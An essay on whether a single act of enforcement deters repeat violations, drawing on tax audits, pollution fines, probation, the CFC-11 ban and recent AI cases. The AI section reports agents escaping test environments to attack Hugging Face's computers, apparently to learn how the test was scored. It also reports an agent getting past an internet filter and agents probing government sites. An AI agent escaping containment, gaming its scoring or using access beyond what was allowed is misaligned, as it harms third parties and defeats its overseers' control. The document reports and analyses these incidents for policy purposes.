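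The auditors found that 36% of the returns understated the tax owed. Reported tax then rose, and the effect was largest two years after the audited tax year. It remained statistically significant for five years and was close to zero by the eighth. Over the five years, the average audit brought in an extra £1,230 through changed reporting, compared with £826 in tax recovered directly. In the final version of the study, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) estimate that 60% to 65% of an audit's revenue comes from changed reporting.

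The effect of an audit faded at different speeds for different kinds of income. The increase in reported pension income was still about 80% of its peak six years later, while the increases in self-employment income and dividends had almost disappeared three years after the peak. If the effect had faded because people gradually stopped expecting another audit, they should have gone back to under-reporting all kinds of income at about the same speed.

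Advani and colleagues attribute this difference to what the tax office learned from the audit. A pension pays much the same every year, so once an auditor has established the true figure, a lower one in a later year looks suspicious. A plumber's profits vary, so the audited figure soon becomes a poor guide to current profits. The estimates for each kind of income are imprecise, but among people with two kinds, the gain faded faster for the less stable kind in eight of ten comparisons.

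After an audit, only people whose returns had contained errors reported more tax, whether or not they had to pay a penalty. People with correct returns had also learned that audits happen, but they had nothing to correct, so their lack of response doesn't show that expecting an audit is unimportant.

*Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) between 2006 and 2009. Tax payments rose substantially after the audits, but the gains were short-lived for income that no employer or bank reports to the IRS. People with volatile incomes also went back to their old behaviour quickly.

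*Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (2015), an earlier draft by DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, found that audits raised reported taxable income by about $1,100 a year, or 2.7%, though its figures may differ from the final ones. Among people with income from their own business, reported business income rose by more than $1,000 in each of the first two years, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after four years. In the fifth and sixth years, these people reported less business income than the comparison group did.

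The IRS tells people when it has selected them at random, while the British tax office doesn't. Yet Advani and colleagues note that the extra revenue over five years was about 1.5 times what the audit recovered directly in both countries. The audited Americans had no reason to think the IRS suspected them in particular, which makes it more plausible that the tax offices' better information explains much of the gain.

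In the running example, punishment could make violations harder to detect because the actor learned how to hide them. An audit can make them easier to detect because the enforcer learns more about the violator, although this knowledge goes out of date.

### The bomb crater effect

In several laboratory experiments, the economist Luigi Mittone and others gave volunteers money, asked them to declare it for tax and audited some of them. Evasion increased immediately after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, after First World War soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place.

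If audits are random, this is a mistake. If a tax office audits 10% of people each year, regardless of earlier audits, someone audited this year still has a 10% chance of being audited next year. Some volunteers may also have evaded more to recover what the audit cost them.

The effect may not matter much for ordinary taxpayers. An experiment with real taxpayers instead of students found no sign of it. Advani and colleagues also found no sign of it in the British records, even when they looked separately at people with correct and incorrect returns.

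Companies may be different. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) found that American corporations gradually became more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, then cut back sharply. In slides from an earlier stage of the research, *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (2013), they describe about 8 million corporate tax records from 1996 to 2009, about 250,000 of them connected to an audit. They compared each firm's taxes, as a share of its earnings, before and after audits.

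Firms audited more than once went almost four years between audits on average. A company that takes more risks in the first year or two after an audit may therefore be right that another is unlikely so soon. It can become cautious again when it expects the auditors back.

Firms also became more aggressive when an audit increased their tax bill. DeBacker and colleagues think this was because the firms had learned how large the penalties were. As in the running example, a penalty smaller than the actor had feared can encourage further violations. But the IRS did not choose these firms at random, so something else about them could explain part of the pattern, and paying less tax isn't necessarily illegal.

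Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that an audit's effect depends on its type. They studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans, of whom more than 3,000 were audited in person and almost 14,000 by post. They compared each audited group with unaudited people who had similar incomes, tax histories and risk scores.

In-person audits that began before people filed their next return raised reported tax by an average of 42% over the following two years. Postal audits at the same stage lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. Postal audits that began later raised reported tax, so the use of letters can't fully explain the drop, and Beer and colleagues don't know the full explanation.

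An in-person audit costs the IRS about $6,400, more than eleven times as much as a postal one. But in a survey, most people who had been through a postal audit said they hadn't been audited. If people don't notice that they've been checked, the checks can't do much to build the enforcer's reputation.

### Crackdowns and short jail stays

Police crackdowns give less precise evidence, because the police usually choose places where crime is already unusually high. Offending fell at first in 15 of the 18 crackdowns in Sherman's review. The effect usually faded, though in a few cases some deterrence lasted after the extra enforcement ended.

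British drivers responded this way when the government introduced roadside breath tests in October 1967. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, when drunk driving was most common, fell by about two-thirds at first, but the effect wore off over the next few years. Drivers had heard a lot about the tests, but the police carried out relatively few, and drivers seem to have realized that the risk was lower than they had feared.

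A programme in Hawaii tried to keep the risk of punishment high. People on probation live at home but must follow rules, such as staying off drugs. In Honolulu, probation officers had often let many violations pass before asking a judge to send someone to prison for years. In 2004, Judge Steven Alm started the programme, called HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement). He warned people that every violation would have a consequence, required frequent random drug tests, and promptly jailed violators, usually for only a few days.

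Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE in 2009 in a trial that randomly assigned 493 people to the programme or to ordinary probation. After a year, 21% of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. In the HOPE group, 13% of drug tests were positive, compared with 46% in the other group.

A larger trial then tested the programme in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, with more than 1,500 people on probation. In 2016, Pamela Lattimore and her colleagues reported that it had not significantly reduced arrests overall, and that at some sites it led to more people losing their probation. The evaluators thought the sites had generally run the programme well, although HOPE's supporters disputed this.

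The larger trial's failure to repeat the Hawaiian results is a reason not to assume that a successful system of enforcement will work elsewhere. It doesn't show that swift, certain punishment is useless. Ordinary probation may have been stricter at the other sites than in Honolulu, which would leave less room for improvement, and Alm may have been unusually good at convincing people that he was on their side.

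HOPE also provides little evidence that one punishment is enough, because the programme kept testing for violations and punished every one it found.

### Certainty against severity

HOPE's short jail stays follow from an old idea in criminology that a small but likely penalty deters people better than a large but unlikely one. Nagin supports this idea mainly as it applies to the chance of getting caught. He finds much weaker evidence that the chance of going to prison once caught deters people, and little evidence that making long sentences longer deters enough crime to justify the cost.

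In one of the studies he reviews, David Lee and Justin McCrary looked at Florida arrest records and found hardly any drop in offending at the eighteenth birthday, even though courts treat offenders much more harshly from that age. Many young offenders may give little weight to a sentence that is years long but unlikely.

Police can also deter crime without catching anyone. Nagin distinguishes between officers who make arrests and officers whose presence makes a crime look too risky to attempt. For example, an officer outside a shop deters a robbery, but only while the officer is there or might soon return.

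The results for mills also suggest that the size of a fine matters less than whether regulators issue one at all. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced the chance of a violation by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would reduce it by about 7%, compared with a 64% reduction after any recent fine. However, their model treats no fine as a fine of zero, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of a larger fine from the effect of being fined at all.

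Some experiments have found that increasing the penalty has a larger effect than increasing the chance of punishment. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, cites Anderson and Stafford (2003) and Friesen (2012). Volunteers in an experiment usually know the exact chance and penalty, whereas offenders have to guess. A rare but severe punishment may deter people better when they can't persuade themselves that it will never happen to them.

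### The return of a banned gas

The international ban on CFC-11, an industrial gas that damages the ozone layer, shows what monitoring can do when the violators are companies in another country. Manufacturers used the gas mainly to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to end almost all production by 2010.

Scientists measure the gas at remote stations around the world. Its concentration should have fallen at a steady or increasing rate after production ended, but the decline slowed from about 2012. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and his colleagues reported that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%. Countries had reported almost no production, so someone was probably making the gas in secret.

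The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported two months later that foam makers in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 , which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and his colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They estimated that emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12.

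China's government started a campaign of inspections in 2018 and shut down illegal production. A court later sent the head of a foam company to prison. In 2021, Montzka's team reported that global emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–12. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the average for 2014–17.

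The inspections probably don't explain the whole decline. Park's team also measured other gases linked to making CFC-11, and these fell one to two years before CFC-11 did. This suggests production was already declining in 2017 and 2018, partly before the first scientific report. A wider Chinese campaign against polluting factories in those years may have contributed.

The 2022 UN-backed scientific assessment of the ozone layer found that CFC-11 emissions were still low in 2020. The ban therefore held for at least a year or two after the decline, which is shorter than the gains from many tax audits last. Scientists measuring future emissions will also have to distinguish new production from leaks, because foam made with illegal CFC-11 will release it for decades. Park's team estimated that eastern China had up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before the violations, much of it in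 foam.

Monitoring covered some regions better than others. Stations in South Korea and Japan could detect emissions from eastern China because the wind carried the gas to them, but much of the rest of the global rise in emissions was never traced. A company that used CFC-11 far from any station would have been much harder to find.

### Why states are harder to deter

| Enforcement | How long the effect lasted | Effect on others |
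|---|---|---|
| Fine on one paper mill | Clearly one year, perhaps two | Almost as large as on the fined mill |
| British tax audit | At least five years on average, less for unstable income | Not measured |
| American corporate tax audit | Behaviour worsened for a few years, then improved | Not clear |
| Police crackdowns | Usually faded, sometimes before the crackdown ended | Meant to deter everyone in the area |
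| Action against CFC-11 production | At least until 2020 | Not measured separately |

The effects lasted longest where the enforcer could still check what the violator was doing. The tax office could compare a pension with the previous year's, but the police in Britain still had to stop a driver to find out whether he was drunk. The mills' monthly reports may also explain why a single fine affected so many mills, since every manager knew the regulator would see the next violation too.

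These results apply only partly to states. The paper mills answered to a regulator that would still exist the next year, could enforce its rules through the courts and was legally required to inspect each large mill at least once a year. Governments have no such regulator. The enforcer is usually another state or an alliance, which may lose interest or have a new leader by the next violation. Powerful states can also protect a violator, as Russia did when it vetoed further work by the investigators in Syria.

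The stakes are different too. A mill pollutes to save money, and its managers don't expect the regulator to destroy the company if it complies. A government in Assad's position is fighting for its survival and could be destroyed even if it complies. A penalty large enough to deter a company may be too small to deter such a government, and a much larger one may start a war.

A punished company also rarely fights back, and neighbouring companies have little reason to feel threatened by its fine. After the Osirak raid, other governments protected their own nuclear plants, a less welcome spillover than the one among paper mills.

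The CFC-11 case is closer to an international red line than the others, but the Chinese government still did the enforcing. It could close the illegal factories without giving up anything it needed, and other countries didn't have to punish China. If the government had been making the gas itself for a purpose it considered vital, the same measurements would have exposed the violation, but no police force could have stopped it.

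## Have AI rules been enforced, and did violations recur?

Governments have so far enforced few rules on AI. The best-documented cases come from privacy law and export controls, and most have little to do with the dangerous capabilities that proposed AI red lines usually cover. With so few cases, even a consistent pattern could be due to chance. If a single punishment stopped half of all violators, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three punished violators would all reoffend. Companies that obey an order also get less news coverage than those that defy it, so the known cases may make enforcement look less effective than it is.

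### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells access to a search engine for them. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of a person and gets back other pictures of them, with links to where they appeared. Several European regulators decided that this violates the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Britain kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU.

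| Date of decision | Regulator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Italy | €20 million |
| May 2022 | Britain | £7.5 million |
| July 2022 | Greece | €20 million |
| October 2022 | France | €20 million |
| April 2023 | France, for ignoring its order | €5.2 million |
| May 2024 | Netherlands | €30.5 million |

In 2022, the French regulator gave Clearview two months to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it already had. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) notice *Facial recognition* (2023), Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so the regulator added the second penalty. The Dutch regulator combined its fine with four orders to end what the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* calls "still ongoing violations". It threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the company disobeyed.

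Clearview seems to have paid none of the EU fines. Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024) reported that it had not paid the French and Greek fines by September 2024, when the Dutch regulator announced its fine. The Austrian privacy campaign group noyb says that Clearview ignored the EU regulators and that they found no way to make it pay. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) reported that Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the Dutch fine "unenforceable" and said that the company had no office or customers in the EU.

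Clearview's EU fines add up to more than six times its annual recurring revenue. That revenue was about $16 million, and the company was not yet profitable, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. But an actor that expects never to pay has an expected penalty of zero, however large the fine, so the extra €5.2 million gave Clearview no new reason to comply.

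Clearview's database kept growing, reaching 40 billion images in November 2023 and 50 billion by the middle of 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. It held more than 60 billion by February 2026, when the US border agency arranged to use it, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. These totals don't show how many new images were of Europeans. But the Dutch regulator said in 2024 that the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct, according to NL Times' *Facial recognition*.

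The regulators may have had more success deterring Clearview's potential customers. The Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations may not use the service, and it can collect fines from them. If Clearview really has no customers in the EU, the threat of fines probably helped keep it out of that market, though Europeans' faces can still appear in searches run elsewhere.

#### Why Clearview complied in Illinois

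Clearview behaved differently in Illinois, which has its own law on biometric data. In May 2022, it settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups brought there. According to the ACLU, the court order permanently bans Clearview from offering its database to most businesses and other private entities anywhere in the United States. It also bans sales to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

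In 2021, the privacy commissioner of British Columbia ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in the province and delete those it had. Clearview said it couldn't, because its software could not tell which faces came from there. A Canadian judge, Karen Horsman, later replied that Clearview had stopped collecting images and blocked searches of residents' data when the Illinois case required it, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*. She saw no reason why it couldn't do the same for British Columbia.

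An American court can seize an American company's assets, so the company has an obvious reason to obey. The Illinois settlement also let Clearview keep a lawful business selling to police in other states. But Clearview told the British courts that the order to delete its British data would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep fighting. We can't tell from one comparison which difference mattered more.

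Clearview challenged its fine in only one of the five European countries, Britain. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner, the British privacy regulator, had no power to impose it. A higher tribunal reversed most of that ruling in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge a year later. Clearview argues that it only captures and organises images, and that British law applies to a foreign company only if the company itself monitors people's behaviour. Its work for foreign police is also in dispute. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, told the court that only governments can claim immunity for such work, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026).

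Even if the regulator won, the lower tribunal would still have to decide Clearview's appeal against the fine itself, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). That decision would come more than four years after the regulator imposed the fine.

Some opponents have therefore targeted Clearview's managers. The Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could hold them personally liable. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where a conviction could bring prison sentences, and pointed out that the executives would be at particular risk if they travelled to Europe. This could work better than another fine, because managers who want to travel to Europe can't ignore its laws as easily as a company with no office there can.

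### Chip smuggling

Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers usually buy the chips legally, ship them to a country where the restrictions don't apply, and then send them to China.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor who allegedly acted as its "fixer", pleaded guilty to four charges in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

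The indictment also alleges that Sun helped set up dummy servers to deceive an American official in December 2025. The official had come to check servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China. American prosecutors had announced other chip-smuggling arrests in August and November of that year, so fear of prosecution did not stop the deception, and may have given the group more reason for it. But the dummies were covering up earlier shipments, so they don't show that the group was still sending new ones.

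Other cases suggest that smuggling continued. In October 2026, police arrested a Californian businessman, Greg Lui, whom prosecutors accuse of shipping $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reported that prosecutors in Taiwan had indicted nine people the month before on charges of illegally exporting Nvidia's B300 chip. Nvidia only began selling that chip in 2025, so if the charges are true, people were still smuggling at least three years after the controls began.

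Prosecution has also been slow compared with cutting off supply. The US Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, ending direct sales. The government announced a criminal investigation only in November 2026, without charging anyone, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

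In the same announcement, officials counted 17 people charged in six investigations under the Trump administration. We can't tell from this number whether smuggling rose or fell, because the government will find more smuggling if it investigates more.

Estimates of total chip smuggling are too uncertain to show whether enforcement reduced it. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, smuggling could halve after a series of arrests without outsiders noticing. The Financial Times estimated that Chinese buyers obtained at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months of 2025, just after the United States had tightened its controls.

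The penalties fall mostly on brokers and sellers, while the Chinese buyers keep the chips and are largely beyond the reach of American courts. An arrest may therefore remove one supplier without reducing demand. If it also makes smuggled chips scarcer, their price rises and the next smuggler can earn more. Legal sales would reduce those earnings. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the restricted chips, the H200, to approved customers in China, but this does little to reduce demand for newer models.

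There are also signs of displacement. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Such deals may be legal, and a Chinese developer that can rent computing power abroad doesn't need to smuggle the chips home. Similarly, a government that was allowed to own chlorine could attack a town without using sarin.

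In response, the Commerce Department said it would require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for some American-headquartered firms, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported in December. This makes the known routes harder to use, and smugglers who relied on them will probably look for others.

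### The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The government was concerned about a report that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards against misuse such as cyber-attacks. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

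The order shows how quickly a government can act against a developer in its own country. Anthropic switched off two of its products worldwide, whereas Britain has spent more than four years trying to enforce one order against Clearview. Unlike a fine, an order to stop doesn't depend on changing what the company expects, because nobody can misuse a model that is switched off.

But that protection lasted only as long as the shutdown. The users who try to get around safeguards lost no more than the customers who had followed the rules. Once the models came back, anyone who still knew a working bypass could try it again. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether punishing a violation prevents the next one.

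The order gave developers a reason to learn who their users are, since a company that can check nationality could obey a similar order without losing all its customers. It may also have given them a reason not to disclose weaknesses in their safeguards, if reporting one might lead to a shutdown.

Biometric Update notes that the order also raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could review that evidence. These questions matter for deterrence as well as fairness, because other developers can't easily avoid a similar order if they don't know how serious a bypass has to be to trigger one. A developer that expects a shutdown whatever it does has less reason to spend money on safeguards.

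### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the test environment and reached the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

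Anthropic disclosed that its own systems had reached other organisations' computers during tests, after a configuration error gave the systems internet access. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government website for health statistics. A government review found that the agent had not seen any sensitive personal data.

These were failures of containment. Neither company had decided to attack anyone, so the calculation in the running example doesn't describe what happened. A penalty could reduce such incidents only by making the developer more careful.

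Suppose agents escape in 20% of tests, and better isolation would reduce this to 5% at a cost to the developer of 3 per test. If every escape brings a penalty of 40, isolation reduces the expected penalty per test from 8 to 2. This saving of 6 exceeds the cost, so the developer pays for isolation. If only 40% of escapes are detected, isolation saves just 2.4, which is less than it costs, and the developer is better off without it.

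Even the careful developer has an escape in 5% of its tests, so the chance of at least one escape in 20 tests is 64%. A second incident after a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the developer ignored the first. Outsiders would need to look at its precautions to find out whether it did.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). The delay set the company back in a competitive industry, but gave it time to strengthen its controls.

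On 20 September, just over three weeks after that run restarted, an agent in training got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked this second pause to incidents during the summer when OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

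The first pause did not end the escapes. But one agent consulting a chatbot did far less harm than hundreds attacking a company, so OpenAI's new controls may have limited the damage. Or the September agent may have had less reason or opportunity to do worse.

We know about several of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. A regulator that fined developers for every escape it heard about would give them a reason to look less closely for escapes or to report fewer of them. Paper mill employees risked prison for false reports. Fines for escaped agents would need a similar safeguard, such as a much larger penalty for hiding an escape than for reporting one.

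### What the law can now impose

The European fines on Clearview came under privacy law. Several newer rules apply specifically to AI.

| Rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's law on frontier AI | $1 million per violation |
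| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord of September 2026 | None |

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of uses outright, including building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database. The Act therefore gives regulators another reason to fine the company, but it doesn't make the fines easier to collect.

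Regulators should have more success with large AI developers, most of which sell their products in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. The Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that wants to keep its European customers can't ignore these powers as Clearview ignored the French regulator.

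California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.005% of annual turnover for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. The EU's rules on general-purpose models allow fines of up to 3%, or $600 million for the same developer. New York explicitly tries to address repeat violations by setting a higher penalty for later ones, though $3 million is hardly more of a threat to a company that size than $1 million. Small fines might still work if developers saw them as a sign that the regulator was watching, as the paper mills apparently did.

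Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a voluntary one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026, promising strong internal controls and cooperation with outside auditors. It sets no consequences for a company that breaks its promise, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

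Outside auditors could make violations easier to detect, but their effect depends largely on whom they report to. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage has happened.

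## Could one enforcement hold an international AI red line?

A regulator can fine a developer that wants to sell its products in the regulator's country. An international red line would also have to bind the governments behind the developers, and some of those governments may be too powerful for anyone to fine. Governments haven't yet agreed on such a line for dangerous AI capabilities. Several proposals for how one might work differ on what should happen when someone crosses it.

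### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. Its organisers don't endorse particular red lines, but their examples include bans on AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that people can't shut down immediately after losing control of them.

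The organisers expect enforcement to work on three levels. A treaty would set the same rules everywhere, so companies couldn't escape them by moving. National governments would license advanced systems, audit them and impose severe penalties on violators. An international body modelled on the IAEA would independently check whether companies and countries complied. The plan doesn't explain who would punish a government that broke the treaty.

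The organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals can agree on such rules. Rivals signed all three, but each has had a serious violation. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, Syria hid part of its chemical arsenal, and factories in China went back to making CFC-11. Only the CFC-11 production stopped soon after outsiders exposed it, and the Chinese government, which controlled the territory, was willing to stop it.

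Weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted. In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Call's organisers had described a more modest goal for the end of 2026, such as a UN resolution inviting negotiations.

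The biggest obstacle is American opposition. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons and for better ways to verify compliance. The American delegate opposed a global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

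A smaller group of countries might agree more easily. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that finding agreement among all 193 UN members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance won't take place until 2027 (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Meanwhile, the United States and China have made a narrow deal on AI incidents. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes the deal as one of several efforts that UN processes might eventually bring together. Most proposals for enforcing a red line also start with the United States and China.

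### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, or AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first country to build it might be able to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals would have good reason to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe the leading AI powers are already in it.

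Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe attacks. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Hackers or insiders could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that wasn't enough, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other assets. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

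This is deterrence by denial, because a government that expects sabotage has little reason to start a project it won't be able to finish. The government couldn't easily protect the project either. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage the project from inside its systems.

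Secret sabotage is a poor deterrent, though. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives attackers cover. But a developer that blames a failed run on a software bug learns nothing about the enforcer's willingness to act, and will probably try again. In the running example, its belief that the enforcer is resolute would stay at 0.05. An open attack would teach it much more, but would also bring the two countries closer to war.

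Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make their readiness to attack common knowledge in advance. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary AI services.

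*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) raises several doubts about MAIM. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction if developers built it soon. They argue that MAIM is stable only if each country can detect and stop a dangerous project faster than its rival can secretly complete one. Developers' security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Barnett and Scher also question whether leaders would destroy a rival's data centres, since most past sabotage of this kind took place in wartime. Even if the United States and China stopped competing for military advantage, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

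### A treaty with force as a last resort

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of the treaty that MIRI's researchers would prefer. Under this treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. People could keep using existing models.

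The draft would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for the set in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Running at half their rated speed, 16 of these chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so a violator couldn't quickly exceed the limit with a set small enough to escape monitoring.

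If one member suspects another of a violation, the accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The treaty's council can then demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber-attacks, seizing chips and air strikes on data centres.

The draft also includes terms meant to reassure the target. An attacker has to announce which activities it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to overthrow a government or annex territory. The United States never made Assad such a promise. Other members agree not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a country that never joined has not agreed to this and may have nuclear weapons.

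The council could be a serious weakness. It initially consists only of the United States and China, and can act only if both agree. Either could therefore block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, just as Russia blocked further work by the investigators in Syria. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence and attack on credible evidence, with the council reviewing the attack afterwards. But if the United States and China accused each other, they would be in much the same position as under MAIM.

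Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents for Protective Actions. They caution that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible. This is sensible, since the 2025 strikes disrupted inspections in Iran.

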